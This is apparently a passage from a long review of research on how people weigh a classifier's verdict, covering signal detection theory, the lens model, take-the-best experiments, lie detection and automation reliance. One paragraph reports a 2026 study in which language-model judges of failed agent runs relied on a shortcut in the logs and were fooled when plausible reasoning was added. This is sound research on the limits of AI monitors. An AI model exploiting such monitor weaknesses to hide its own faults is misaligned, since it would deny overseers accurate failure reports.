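Signal detection theory, a standard framework for yes-or-no judgements, uses the same two rates to measure sensitivity and criterion. Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the rate at which she accepts true flags, F is the rate at which she accepts false ones, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. If H is 90% and F is 50%, d′ is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28. The criterion is c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2, which here is −0.64, and a negative value means that she leans towards accepting. Someone who goes by the flag alone accepts true and false flags equally often, so her d′ is zero. But a d′ of zero doesn't prove that someone goes by the flag alone, because an employee who checks every file for something unrelated to fraud would also score zero.

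*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the framework to people who give an answer before they see the machine's. It measures how often they switch to the machine's answer when they were wrong and the machine is right (HR), and how often they switch when they were right and the machine is wrong (FAR). If p_H and p_AI are the accuracies of the person and the machine, the final accuracy is p_H·p_AI + p_H(1 − p_AI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H)p_AI·HR. For someone who always switches, both rates are 1 and the final accuracy is p_AI. The two rates distinguish a person who takes too little advice from one who can't tell good advice from bad. An office can calculate them only if reviewers record a first answer.

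### Policy capturing and the lens model

Policy capturing takes a person's judgements of many cases, along with the cue values in each case, and uses regression to find the cue weights that best reproduce those judgements. If the cues don't correlate, an employee who considers only payslips will have a large weight on payslips and weights near zero on everything else.

The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, adds a second regression with the same cues. This one predicts the truth, such as whether each request was fraudulent. The lens model equation combines the two:

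r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

- r_a, called achievement, is the correlation between the person's judgements and the truth.
- G, called matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It is high when she weights the cues much as they deserve.
- R_e is the correlation between the truth and its regression's predictions, or how predictable the cases are from these cues.
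- R_s is the correlation between her judgements and her regression's predictions, or how consistently she applies her weights.
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected these figures for 259 sets of cases from 78 papers. On average, r_a was 0.55, G 0.81, R_e 0.79, R_s 0.80 and C 0.05. Average matching (G) was 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more than three. The published version (2008) covers 249 sets from 86 papers.

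An R_s below 1 could come from carelessness or from a rule that isn't a weighted sum, and the equation can't be used to distinguish them. C offers some evidence, because a value other than zero may mean that she is using the cues nonlinearly or using something the researchers left out. When researchers gave people the cues, C averaged 0.03. When people had to find the cues themselves, as a claims officer does in a file, it averaged 0.13, which suggests that they used information the researchers hadn't included. A regression on the fields in a benefits database would likewise miss a letter that the officer read.

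Correlated cues are a worse problem here. If honest applicants nearly always have both a payslip and an employer's letter, while dishonest ones have neither, the regression can't show which of the two the reviewer uses. It might split the weight between them or give most of it to the wrong one. Even precise weights don't show how she reached her decisions. Her payslip weight could be larger than all the other weights combined whether she reads every document or opens only the payslip.

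The equation also requires an independent record of the truth. DWP's refusals cannot serve as one because they are the officer's own judgements. If researchers used them as the truth, G, C and r_a would all equal 1, and she would appear to make no errors.

Researchers also measure how much weight people give to advice from machines. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw a recommendation and then revised their forecast. When the recommendation came from a personal AI, its fitted weight was 0.55. A common alternative, weight of advice, is how far a person moves toward the recommendation, as a fraction of the distance between it and their first forecast. It was 0.41 for the same AI, excluding rounds where the first forecast and the recommendation were less than five units apart. Averages like these can't distinguish a person who always moves halfway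 from one who copies the machine half the time and ignores it otherwise.

A machine learning program can replace the regression when the data are office records rather than results from a designed experiment. In *Tracking strategy changes using machine learning classifiers*, Moss, Wong and colleagues (2021) trained programs to predict which item a person would pick next from a queue, then examined which features the programs relied on. In simulations with known strategies, the programs did worse when a strategy was complex relative to the amount of data or changed too often. The programs produce a ranked list of features, which might show that an officer relies on payslips but would not show how she combines them with other information.

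### Changing one cue and holding the rest fixed

An experiment can separate the effects of cues that are too closely correlated for a regression to separate. Researchers prepare two copies of a file that differ only in one respect, such as the payslip or the verdict, and give them to different reviewers, or to the same reviewer weeks apart. If decisions differ between the copies, the cue caused the difference. To show that it is the only cue, the researchers must also change each of the others and find that decisions stay the same. Some changes also make a file odd, such as adding a payslip from a month in which the applicant says he was unemployed, and a reviewer may react to the oddity.

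Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, ran a careful version of this test, although their judges were language models, not people. The judges read the log of a failed run by an AI agent and named the step that caused the failure. In one set of logs, the agent's written reasoning stopped straight after the faulty step, so a judge could find that step without understanding the error. Models trained on these logs were right at least 99.7% of the time. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error where it was. The trained models' accuracy fell by between 31 and 99 points. Accuracy fell by at most nine points for models without that training and for a simple program that could not see where the reasoning stopped, which indicates how much the added text alone lowered accuracy.

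When the trained models answered again, at most 8.4% of their earlier answers moved to the step where the reasoning now ended. Most of the other new answers picked a different wrong step. An experimenter who moves a highlight on a reviewer's screen should therefore count how often the reviewer's decisions get worse as well as how often they follow the highlight. Xu and Gao also measure accuracy on only the cases where the cue gives the wrong answer. If a reviewer relies on the classifier's verdict, those cases are the classifier's mistakes, and her accuracy on them would be close to zero however high her overall accuracy.

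### Clicks, gaze, time and self-report

Process tracing records how people look up information before they decide. Usually, each piece of information sits behind a closed box on a screen, and the computer logs which boxes a person opens, in which order and for how long. Alternatively, an eye tracker records where the person looks. Researchers then work out what share of the information the person viewed and in what pattern. Someone who follows take-the-best should often leave boxes closed, while someone who adds up all the cues should open every box.

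Click records can rule out a cue but can't show that a reviewer used it. The contents of the bank's letter can't have affected her decision if she never opened it, but she may have opened it and ignored it. Having to click may also discourage people from looking at things they would have glanced at on paper.

Response times can also help detect one-cue judgement. A person who uses only the first cue has no reason to slow down when the others contradict it. In Hilbig's brand data, the people in the one-cue category under the 40% limit slowed down when the quality rating opposed the familiar brand, so at least some of them had probably taken in the rating. Under the 20% limit the evidence of slowing was weak, but only ten people remained in the category.

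In *Processing of recognition information and additional cues*, Glöckner and Bröder (2011) had people each compare 120 pairs of cities. Classifying people by their choices alone assigned up to 36% of them to one-cue and similar rules. Fitting choices, response times and confidence ratings together lowered the figure to 22.5%, and a model that weighs all the cues at once best described the other 77.5%. A classification that uses only decisions is therefore likely to overcount people who rely on one cue.

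Researchers can also ask people how much weight they give each cue and compare the answers with the captured weights. The two usually match only partly. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used data on 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of AI answers mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers. People who valued a quality such as factual accuracy did favour models that other participants saw as strong on it, but they did not favour answers that scored higher on a measure of that quality computed from the text. Features the survey had not mentioned, such as length and formatting, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings.

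A reviewer whose stated and captured weights differ may lack insight into her own judgement, but there are more ordinary explanations. She may mean something by "credible work history" that a count of payslips doesn't measure. The captured weights may also be inaccurate. Chen and colleagues had a median of six conversations per person, and found that the individual weights were badly estimated even though people did differ in stable ways.

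### A test for people who review a classifier

No single method is enough, but they could be combined into a workable experiment for an office that shows its reviewers a verdict. The researchers write test files at four levels of evidence, from strong evidence of honesty to strong evidence of fraud. They prepare each file with the verdict "high risk", the verdict "low risk" or no verdict, and randomly assign these versions to reviewers. Because the verdict is unrelated to the contents of the file, reviewers can't agree with it merely because they and the classifier relied on the same cues.

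The table gives the expected refusals per 100 files for three reviewers, first when the verdict is "high risk" and then when it is "low risk". The verdict follower ignores the file and errs 20% of the time. The switcher follows the verdict on 60% of files and judges the others correctly from the evidence. The weigher starts with odds of fraud of 1/16, 1/2, 2 or 16, depending on the evidence, then multiplies them by 4 if the verdict is "high risk" or divides them by 4 if it is "low risk".

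| Evidence in the file | Verdict follower | Switcher | Weigher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly honest | 80 / 20 | 60 / 0 | 20 / 2 |
| Leaning honest | 80 / 20 | 60 / 0 | 67 / 11 |
| Leaning fraudulent | 80 / 20 | 100 / 40 | 89 / 33 |
| Strongly fraudulent | 80 / 20 | 100 / 40 | 98 / 80 |

For the first two employees, the verdict changes the number of refusals by 60 at every level of evidence, but only the switcher's refusals rise with the evidence. The weigher relies on the verdict mainly when the file is unclear, which is arguably what a good reviewer should do. An employee who looks only for payslips would refuse equally often under either verdict. To detect such an employee, the researchers include files with and without a payslip at each level and adjust the other documents to keep the level the same.

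The analysis has to treat each reviewer separately, because a team in which 60% of people always follow the verdict and 40% always read the file would look the same on average as a reviewer who switches between the two. With 30 files for each of the twelve combinations of evidence and verdict, every reviewer makes 360 decisions. The researchers should choose the candidate rules and the error limit beforehand, and use simulated reviewers to check that the analysis identifies the rule each one follows. They can have reviewers click to open each document, which records what each person opens, and ask each reviewer at the end how she made her decisions. The files without a verdict show how she judges the evidence on her own.

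The verdict is useless in these files, so someone who judged 360 of them in a row might notice and stop relying on it. It would be safer to mix about ten a day into the ordinary work, where the verdicts are as good as usual, though the experiment would then take 36 working days.

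## Experiments on one-cue judgement without a machine

Most direct tests of take-the-best on people use an investment game. A player picks which of two invented companies' shares will be more profitable, using a few yes-or-no facts about each company, such as whether its share price has been rising. Correct picks earn money. The game has no classifier and no case file, but the player usually has to ask for each cue, so the researchers know which cues she looked at.

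### Paying for another cue

In 2000 Arndt Bröder ran a version in which players paid for each cue. Newell and Shanks report in *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?* (2003) that about 65% of his players fitted take-the-best when cues were expensive, and about 15% when they were cheap or free. However, Bröder told players how valid each cue was and sold the cues only in that order, so players had little to decide except when to stop buying.

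Newell and Shanks let players buy cues in any order. Sixteen people made 60 practice choices with all four cues on display, then 120 choices in which each cue cost 1p. Half the players earned 5p for a correct choice, and the other half earned 10p. The cues' validities ranged from 69% to 80%. Chance also affected the outcomes, so a company with every cue in its favour sometimes lost.

Take-the-best stops buying cues once one has separated the two companies. The 5p players broke this rule on 15% of trials, and the 10p players on 64%. The 15% figure overstates how closely the 5p players followed take-the-best, because two of them mostly guessed without buying anything and others bought the cues in an odd order. Only one of the sixteen behaved like a take-the-best user throughout.

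The next two experiments made the rule easier to follow. In the first, 12 players got a hint about which cues were most useful. Ten bought the cues in the right order, but only four usually stopped buying when take-the-best would. In the second, 24 players got the same hint and chance was removed, so the company with the better record always won. Eleven used the right order and rarely bought more than they needed. Newell and Shanks put the share of take-the-best users at 75%, but that figure covers only the 16 people who ordered the cues correctly, and it seems to include one who guessed on 86% of trials.

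The extra cues were not worth their price. In the experiment without chance, a strict follower of take-the-best would have earned £3.50 over the 120 choices, while someone who bought every cue would have earned £1.20, less than the £3.00 expected from guessing. One player who bought every cue earned 75p, and another who never bought an unnecessary cue earned £3.47, though both chose correctly 91.6% of the time. Some players in the earlier version, which involved chance, said they weren't confident enough in a single fact after seeing the "wrong" company win a few times.

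### What moves people towards one cue

In *Challenging some common beliefs*, Bröder and Newell (2008) review a decade of these games, mostly their own. High prices might put people off buying cues even when the cues were worth it, so Bröder and his colleagues kept the price fixed and varied whether buying extra cues was profitable. Across 11 conditions, the share of players using take-the-best rose with its payoff (a correlation of 0.83), but in every condition a significant minority used the less profitable strategy.

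In an experiment by Bröder and Schiffer, distracted people were less likely to rely on one cue. Half of the players had to count how often the number nine appeared in a stream of digits while they made their choices. Only 26% of them fitted take-the-best, compared with 60% of the players who did not count, and the other 74% fitted rules that combine cues. Take-the-best earned slightly more in the game, and Bröder and Newell conclude that adding up a few visible facts takes little effort, whereas working out which strategy earns more takes a lot. They limit the claim to problems of about this size, with at most three options and six cues, nearly all of them yes-or-no. A benefit file with 40 pages of documents is well outside that range.

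| Conditions | Players who fitted take-the-best |
|---|---|
| Bröder: expensive cues, sold in order of validity | about 65% |
| Bröder: cheap or free cues | about 15% |
| Newell and Shanks: players have to learn the order | 1 of 16 |
| Newell and Shanks: players get a hint, chance affects outcomes | 4 of 12 |
| Newell and Shanks: players get a hint, no chance | 11 of 24 |
| Bröder and Schiffer: no second task | 60% |
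| Bröder and Schiffer: counting digits at the same time | 26% |

The percentages come from the players' choices and the counts mainly from what they bought, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

Having to remember the cues has the opposite effect to counting digits. In one of Bröder and Schiffer's games, players memorised details about the suspects in an invented crime and later judged from memory which of two was more likely to be guilty. Take-the-best was much more common in such games than when the facts were on a screen, and a second task made it more common still. Time pressure also narrows the search. Rieskamp and Hoffrage (1999) asked people to pick the most profitable of four companies using six cues. Under high time pressure, people looked at less information and matched the time they spent on each cue more closely to its validity. Newell and Shanks note that this fits take-the-best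 but also several other rules that go through the cues one by one.

Habit also affects which strategy people use. Bröder and Schiffer changed the payoffs after 80 choices, so that the strategy players had settled on was no longer the best. Most kept using it, and a hint about the change helped only a little. Players who had been combining cues were even slower to adapt than those who had been using one. If claims officers are like these players, they may keep checking the same document after their department retrains the classifier, even if the new version already takes that document into account.

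How a file presents its evidence may matter more than who reads it. Bröder tried 15 personality measures and found none that predicted a player's strategy, but Newell and Shanks found a large difference when they changed the presentation. Take-the-best gives the wrong answer for eight of the pairs in their game, because the weaker cues together outweigh the best one. When players bought cues one at a time on a computer, 11 of the 24 got all eight wrong. On a paper questionnaire with every cue in view, only two did. The cues on paper were also free, so we can't tell whether the price or the layout made the difference. Office reviewers also face an obstacle to seeing evidence when a document takes three clicks and a password to open.

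When cues are easy to look up, most participants start out wanting to use all of them. Bröder and Newell describe one experiment in which 38% of participants even kept paying for a useless cue.

### Between one cue and all of them

Counting how many people use each rule assumes that the rules are distinct. Bröder and Newell suggest that people may instead all gather evidence until they have enough, and differ only in how much they require. Someone who requires little would stop at the first useful cue and appear to follow take-the-best.

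*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) offers similar evidence from human choices. It describes a system of language-model agents that designs experiments, recruits people online and revises its theories based on the results. In one run, 250 people chose between products that several experts had rated yes or no, and the system told them how reliable each expert was. The theory that best predicted their choices was a weighted sum with one adjustable setting, an exponent that each person applies to the experts' reliabilities before adding.

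Suppose four cues have validities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. With an exponent of 0, every weight becomes 1 and the person is tallying. With an exponent of 1, the weights equal the validities, and the other three cues together outweigh the best one (2.1 against 0.9). With an exponent of 10, the weights are about 0.35, 0.11, 0.03 and 0.01. Each cue now outweighs all the lower ones combined, so the person makes the same choices as someone following take-the-best.

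Jagadish and colleagues then tested the theory on an older data set with exactly these four validities, comparing the predicted and actual shares of people choosing each option. The adjustable sum was typically off by about 19 percentage points, the ordinary weighted sum by 23, and take-the-best and tallying by 28 each. In the system's own experiments, the adjustable sum (the weigher of the previous section) also did much better than a theory in which people switch between take-the-best and a weighted sum (the switcher).

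These figures describe groups, so they don't show what share of people used each rule. They also don't rule out that some people looked at only one cue, because choices alone can't show which cues a person looked at.

In another run the experts gave number ratings, such as 4 out of 5, and people gave a very large lead on one cue less weight than moderate leads on several. The researchers preregistered their predictions and confirmed the pattern with new participants. Where this theory and take-the-best favoured different products, people chose the theory's product about 63% of the time. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* describes a rule, developed on simulated people, that falls between the two. It checks the cues in order of validity and may stop at one where the options differ enough, but otherwise adds up all the cues. Its predictions of the human choices in this run were off by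 about 14 points, compared with 33 for take-the-best. People may well decide easy cases on one cue and weigh more cues in harder ones.

### Magistrates and traffic judges

Professionals who decide about real people have often been given another professional's opinion first. When a court adjourns a case, English magistrates may release the defendant on bail, with or without conditions, or keep the defendant in custody (Dhami, 2001, *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*). In *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003), Dhami tested two models of bail decisions in two London courts. One follows the principles of due process and weighs the relevant facts. The other, the matching heuristic, checks a few cues in order and makes a strict decision as soon as one cue points to it.

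The simple model predicted the decisions better in both courts. Its cues were what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had decided, and Dhami describes the judges as "passing the buck". This is the closest parallel to a reviewer who follows a classifier's flag, because the leading cue is someone else's decision.

Dhami also found no significant relation between the earlier decisions and the characteristics of the case, which suggests that the magistrates and police did not agree simply because both were responding to the facts on record. Both might still have been responding to something that Dhami did not record, such as an impression of the defendant.

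In traffic courts, however, where a judge sentences many hundreds of offenders a year, the matching heuristic did not outperform weighing models. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, compared them on 639 case files, letting each model use as many variables as suited it best and checking the models on different subsets of the files. Since Bröder had also faulted the method of Dhami's related 2001 study with Ayton, the bail result is best treated as a plausible account of those two courts. A firmer test would be to give magistrates files that differ only in the police decision.

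### Nine studies of lie detection

The best evidence that one cue can help people comes from lie detection. People tell lies from truths with about 54% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and many wrongly believe that liars look away. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023), people judged a single cue, usually how detailed a statement was. People tend to give more detail when they truthfully describe something that happened to them.

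The table uses Cohen's d, which here is the average difference between a judge's ratings of true and false statements, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across judges. A d of 0 means that judges rated true and false statements the same on average, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large. The last two studies instead report the percentage of correct decisions.

| Study | Judges | Comparison group | One good cue |
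|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 0.10 (any cue) | 0.89 (verifiability) |
| 2 and 3 | 338 | 0.06 (any cue) | 1.11 (detail), 1.05 (verifiability) |
| 4 | 192 | 0.01 (any cue) | 0.75 (detail) |
| 5 | 150 | none | 0.97 (told the purpose), 1.02 (not told) |
| 6 | 4 interviewers | none | 1.86 (detail) |
| 7 | 171 | 0.21 (looking away) | 1.73 (detail) |
| 8 | 146 | 54.3% (four cues) | 58.9% (detail) |
| 9 | 405 | 59.1% (four cues) | 66.4% (detail) |

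In Study 1, psychology students read handwritten accounts of what someone had been doing on campus. Half the accounts came from people who had just acted out the theft of an exam and were hiding it. One group of students rated how truthful each account was, using any cue they liked. The other rated only how verifiable it was, meaning whether it mentioned things like a card payment or a witness, and heard nothing about lying. Studies 2 and 3 repeated this online and added a third group, which rated how detailed each account was. On a scale from −100 to 100, the detail group gave true accounts 37 on average and false ones 15. The unguided group gave them 27 and 25, despite a bonus for accuracy. Study 2 alone was too small to establish the difference between the groups, so Verschuere and colleagues ran Study 3 with about twice as many people and combined the two.

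Study 4 obtained the same result with German interview transcripts. Study 5 tested whether telling people that the aim was to catch liars would bring back their stereotypes and worsen their ratings of detail, and found little sign that it did. In Study 7, judges watched videos and rated either detail or how much the speaker looked away. Looking away barely separated liars from truth-tellers, so judging one cue helps only if the cue is a good one.

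These large effects are weaker evidence about decisions than they seem, because most of the single-cue judges only rated detail and never decided whether anyone was lying. The researchers then compared the ratings with the truth. To get verdicts from Studies 2 and 3, they averaged the ratings for each statement and classified the statements in each study using a cut-off from the other. This was right 65–70% of the time, compared with 50–52% for the unguided ratings. But these verdicts came from a group's pooled ratings, whereas a claims officer works alone.

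In Study 6, individuals did make the decisions. Four interviewers questioned 44 people and rated how much detail each person gave from 0 to 10, using the rule that a score of 6 or more meant the person was truthful. They correctly judged 91% of the truth-tellers and 67% of the liars, or 79% overall, but the study had no comparison group of interviewers working without the rule.

Studies 8 and 9 are therefore the best guide to how much one person gains from using a single cue. Everyone rated detail and then decided whether the statement was true. Half also rated emotion, unexpected complications and admissions of not remembering. The people who rated only detail were more accurate by about 5 points in Study 8, where the statistical evidence was weak, and by 7 in the larger Study 9. Those who rated all four cues had no instructions for combining detail, the good cue, with the other three. If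 they gave all four equal weight, that alone could have reduced their accuracy, as in the earlier calculations.

### When the liar holds your gaze

Most of those judges read text, whereas a caseworker may meet the claimant or see a video. A follow-up paper, *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic* (Lob, Chakir and colleagues, 2024), reports three studies with 109, 88 and 144 people. In all three, judges using the detail rule with the same cut-off of 6 were more accurate than unguided judges.

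The first study compared text with video, and seeing the speaker did not make judgements worse. The other two used misleading behaviour, with truth-tellers looking away and liars keeping eye contact. This affected the people using the rule, but they still did better than the unguided judges. The third study added a group told to judge by whether the speaker looked away, to check that the benefit came from the choice of cue.

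Someone's gaze could influence a judge who decides on detail alone by changing how much detail they seem to give. In the first study, judges applied the cut-off to their own scores in 94.7% of cases. If they did so in the later studies too, the gaze must have worked mainly through the scores, so that a confident liar seemed to give more detail. A one-cue rule keeps other impressions out of the last step, but they can still affect how a person judges the cue. In the same way, a red banner could influence a reviewer who decides only on whether a tenancy agreement "looks genuine".

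### Being given a cue and choosing one

Verschuere and colleagues point out that unguided judges say they use several cues and actually do, so the lie-detection results don't show that people use one cue when left to themselves. They also cite an experiment in which people rated statements on 11 cues before deciding who was lying. These people correctly rated the true statements as more detailed, and detail was the best cue, yet their decisions were no better than chance.

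So people can do well with a good cue that someone assigns to them without being inclined to choose it themselves. The investment games show a milder form of this gap, since many players who had a hint about the best cue still bought the others. A training exercise in which claims officers do well by checking only payslips would therefore be weak evidence of how they normally decide.

An office that wanted to assign a cue would need to know which one to pick. Verschuere and colleagues could measure how well detail separated lies from truth because they had told people to lie, but benefit offices rarely know for certain who was honest. Verschuere and colleagues also expect other cues to work better in other settings, and the statements they used all concerned recent events that a truthful person could describe. People can also imitate a cue once they know that it decides cases. Unlike judges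 in some other lie-detection experiments, these judges did not see a classifier's verdict beside the statement. A verdict would have given them a cue that takes no effort to read and that nobody needs to assign.

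## Experiments in which the classifier's verdict is one of the cues

Some experiments show people a machine's verdict beside the evidence and let them overrule it. Researchers can then ask how much the verdict influences people and how much it should.

### One reviewer, two criteria

Signal detection theory can be used to calculate how much a classifier's verdict should influence a reviewer. A reviewer who works alone has one criterion, the amount of evidence she requires before she calls a request fraudulent. She should require less if a classifier has flagged the request, because fraud is then more likely from the start, and more if the classifier has cleared it. An ideal reviewer therefore has two criteria, one for each verdict. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculate how far apart the two should be.

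They write a criterion as a likelihood ratio, β. If β is 3, she refuses a request only when the contents of the file are at least three times as typical of fraud as of honesty. Without a machine, the best value is

β = U × (1 − p) / p

where p is the proportion of fraudulent requests and U is the cost of refusing an honest applicant divided by the cost of paying a dishonest one. Now add a classifier that flags a share H of the fraudulent requests and a share F of the honest ones. After a flag she should multiply β by F/H, and after a clearance by (1 − F)/(1 − H).

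Meyer and Kuchar's example can be applied to benefit claims. If fraudulent and honest claims are equally common and a wrongful refusal is half as bad as a missed fraud, the optimal threshold β starts at 0.5. The classifier is mediocre, flagging 79% of fraudulent claims (H) and 42% of honest ones (F). β falls to about 0.27 after a flag and rises to about 1.4 after a clearance.

U and p affect both criteria equally, so the ratio between the two depends only on the machine. Reviewers should therefore make the same adjustment for a given verdict, however well they read files. The weigher in the test proposed earlier made this adjustment when she multiplied or divided her odds of fraud by 4.

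The two forms of one-cue review lie at the ends of this scale. A reviewer who uses the same criterion after either verdict is ignoring the machine. If her criteria are so far apart that nothing in a file could make her overrule the machine, she is obeying it. She should ignore a machine that flags honest and fraudulent requests equally often, and obey one that never errs.

For machines in between, the gain from combining the two is often small. Meyer and Kuchar give an approximation for the best sensitivity that a reviewer and a machine can reach together:

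d′ = √(d′_H² + d′_A² − 0.3 × d′_H × d′_A)

where d′_H is the reviewer's sensitivity and d′_A the machine's. By their exact calculations, a reviewer with a d′ of 1 reaches 1.08 with a machine of 0.5, about 1.3 with a machine of 1, and 2.06 with a machine of 2. With the best of these machines she adds almost nothing even if she does everything right. The figures also assume that her evidence and the machine's are independent within each kind of case. When they overlap, as they usually will in an office, the gain is smaller still.

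Spacing the criteria badly can cause larger losses. If a good reviewer sets her criteria too far apart with a poor machine, the pair does worse than she would alone, and if a poor reviewer sets them too close together with a good machine, the pair does worse than the machine. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people tended to make both mistakes, giving valid machines too little weight and useless ones too much. In one simulated production task, they kept responding to a warning light that was unrelated to the state of the system.

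### The inspectors who overruled a good machine

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked 60 students to act as quality inspectors in an imaginary factory. Each item was a rectangle on the screen. Defective items, 40% of the total, were longer on average than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped. A small square above the rectangle showed a classifier's verdict, red for defective and green for intact. Students gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

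Douer and Meyer changed the overlap to set how well participants could tell the items apart, at a d′ of 1 or 2.3. Every participant worked through 100 items with a poor machine (d′ of 1, right 69% of the time) and 100 with a good one (d′ of 2.3, right 87% of the time). The first 50 items with each machine were for learning.

Douer and Meyer wanted to know how much of the outcome was the person's own doing. Their measure, which they call responsibility, is

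R = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Here X is the person's decision, Y is the machine's verdict, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits (not the hit rate above). H(X) is our uncertainty about her decision before we know the verdict, and H(X|Y) is our uncertainty afterward. If she always obeys, we can predict her decision exactly from the verdict, and R is 0. If her decisions are unrelated to the verdict, R is 1.

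The table compares the measured values with those of an ideal participant. The spacing is the distance, in standard deviations, between the two cutoffs on the scale of rectangle lengths. The last two rows come from a second experiment with 30 students.

| Person's d′ | Machine's d′ | Ideal R | Measured R | Ideal spacing | Actual spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
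| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 (repeat) | 12% | 43% | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.3, with a low threshold | 73% | 85% | 5.0 | 0.7 |

Participants mostly came close to the ideal, except when people who were poor at the task worked with a machine that was good at it. Their combined d′ was then 2.0, so they would have done better to rely only on the machine's light.

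In the repeat, these participants' average cutoffs were one standard deviation either side of the middle. A person with exactly those cutoffs would overrule the light on only about one item in ten, so a measured responsibility of 43% or 46% does not mean that the participants made nearly half the decisions themselves. The table shows this calculation for 1,000 items, along with four other inspectors whose eyesight is equally poor. The switcher follows the light on 72% of items and uses only the rectangle on the rest. The slipper always means to follow the light but presses the wrong button on a random tenth of items.

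| Inspector | Overrules | Rightly | Wrongly | Combined d′ | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the light | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 | 0% |
| Ideal | 15 | 9 | 6 | 2.3 | 12% |
| Weigher with the average cutoffs | 97 | 39 | 58 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Switcher | 100 | 24 | 76 | 1.9 | 47% |
| Slipper | 100 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 1.7 | 47% |

The ideal inspector agrees with the light on more than 98% of items, so an auditor would find it very hard to tell her from someone who never looks at the rectangles. In this factory the difference would hardly matter, because she prevents three errors per thousand items by looking at them.

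The last three inspectors have the same responsibility (R), although the slipper departs from the verdict only by accident. R measures how far decisions depart from the verdict, whether through judgement or noise. Someone who tossed a coin for every item would score 100%. The participants' combined d′ of 2.0 is above the slipper's, so they probably used the rectangles to some extent when they overruled the classifier. It lies between the switcher's and the weigher's, which are too close together for averages over 30 people to show which strategy the participants used.

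Many fraud classifiers resemble the machine with the low threshold. In the experiment's story, its makers badly want to avoid missing a defect, so it flags 99.6% of defective items and also 65% of intact ones. Its red light is right only 51% of the time, but its green light is right 99% of the time. Participants responded almost perfectly to the red light, relying on their own eyes. After a green light, they should have rejected an item only on overwhelming evidence, with a cutoff of 4.6. Their average cutoff was 0.6, at which a person would overrule about one green light in seven, nearly always wrongly. Participants did not adopt the one-cue rule of accepting every item with a green light, although it was practically ideal for this machine.

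*Leaving money on the table* (2025) found the same shortfall in 127 people who did a detection task with and without an aid. The difficulty of the task and the reliability of the aid varied between people. Their use of the aid always fell short of the ideal, most of all when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. Those are the conditions in which one would most expect people to go by the verdict alone.

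### A lie detector that nobody followed

Bruno Verschuere, whose studies found that judging detail alone helps people spot lies, had earlier tested giving people a machine's opinion instead of a good cue. For *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) collected 1,640 written statements about people's plans for the coming week, some of them false. They trained a program on counts of different categories of words in 80% of the statements. Then 586 people judged 325 of the remaining statements on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive), with a bonus for each correct answer.

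For one group, the slider started in the middle. For a second group, it started at the program's own score, and they could move it anywhere. A third group could move it by only ten points in either direction. The researchers averaged about three people's ratings for each statement before counting it as right or wrong.

| Who decides | Correct overall | Lies detected | Truths recognised | Agreement with the program |
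|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 69% | 76% | 60% | |
| People who never saw its verdict | 50% | 24% | 78% | 47% |
| People free to overrule it | 51% | 25% | 76% | 47% |
| People who could adjust it by ten points | 67% | 60% | 74% | 84% |

People who were completely free to overrule the classifier did no better than chance. *How humans impair automated deception detection performance* (2021), the published version, reports the same result.

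In the last column, people who saw the program's verdict agreed with it on 46.8% of statements, and people who didn't see it agreed on 47.1%. The share of cases in which people deferred, which is α in the earlier agreement formula θ + (1 − θ)α, therefore comes out at zero. The program called roughly 58% of the statements deceptive and people called about 25% deceptive, so they would agree on about 46% by chance. The verdict seems to have had no effect, even though people had to drag the slider away from it to disagree.

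Reading the statements did little to help participants tell lies from truths, since they called both "deceptive" about equally often. Their judgments mainly reflected a strong tendency to believe what they read, known as the truth bias. This bias was, if anything, stronger in the group that could overrule the verdict than in the group that saw no verdict.

The experiment predates ChatGPT, so it is a dated guide to how people treat AI today. The instructions described the lie-detection program as an artificial intelligence trained on some statements but did not say how often it was right, which gave participants some reason to ignore it.

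### Do people reject confident accusations?

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment, in which participants did learn how often the machine was right. Each of the 373 participants read ten written statements about surgery, car accidents or missed deadlines at work. Beside each statement was a rating, supposedly from a lie detector, on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true). The researchers made up these ratings so that they could show verdicts at five levels of confidence. They told half of the participants that the detector was 89% accurate and the other half that it was 54% accurate, and its verdicts were right about that often. Participants gave their own rating on an identical slider that started at zero.

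With the accurate detector, participants' ratings had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the detector alone. With the inaccurate detector, the AUCs were 0.57 for participants and 0.54 for the detector, which is not a reliable difference. So participants with the accurate detector did worse than the detector alone, as the factory inspectors did.

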